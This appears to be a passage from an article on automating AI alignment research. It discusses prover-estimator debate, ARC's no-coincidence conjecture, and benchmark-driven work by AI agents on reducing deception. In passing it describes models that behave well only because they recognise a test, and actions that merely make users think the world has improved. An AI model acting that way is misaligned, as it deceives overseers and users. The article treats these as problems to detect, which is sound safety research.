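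Debate with counterarguments falls in between. UK AISI asks for a version of prover-estimator debate in which each side can again answer the other's statements, without bringing back obfuscated arguments. A model could propose many protocols and try to prove theorems about them. People would still have to decide whether the theorems' assumptions were plausible for real debaters, as they must for the stability assumption in prover-estimator debate.

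The no-coincidence conjecture is stated precisely, but that is not enough to make it tractable. ARC doubts that it can be proved, and disproving it outright is out of reach for now. Because the conjecture is weaker than NP = coNP, a refutation would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. A model could realistically contribute a refutation that relies on an unproved assumption, or a candidate for the verification algorithm V that survives every attempt to break it. Finding a good V seems to require an idea about what counts as an explanation.

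Explaining the behavior of trained networks is not yet a clearly defined problem. Christiano hopes that if gradient descent can find a complicated behavior, a similar search can find its explanation, though he puts the chance of this below one half. The search would need only computing power once someone had specified what it should look for, but ARC does not yet have a satisfactory format for describing a network's structure.

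The two remaining problems are not yet defined precisely enough for a prover to start on them. ARC would like to detect when a model performs well on an input "for the wrong reasons", for example because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to the group's own overview, "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. One difficulty is distinguishing actions that improve the world from actions that only make the user think it has improved. A model could write dozens of candidate definitions in an afternoon and prove theorems about each. Faster proofs could even add to researchers' work, because they would have to examine every candidate unless they had a way to tell which one captures the distinction.

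### Alignment research with a score

Automation has succeeded on some alignment problems that don't require proving theorems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, including deception. The agents' score measured how much of the gap between a model's original safety result and a perfect one their method closed. Raising a result from 60% to 90%, for example, closes three quarters of the gap.

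On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit of behavior over several turns of conversation. These results make it less likely that the agents had only learned to satisfy one benchmark.

The benchmarks gave the agents a fixed target and a quick way to measure progress toward it, which the conceptual problems in the table lack. The experiment is therefore good evidence about known failures that people can already test for. ARC's work and debate are both meant for problems that such tests can miss, so those problems could remain even after a perfect score on a safety benchmark.
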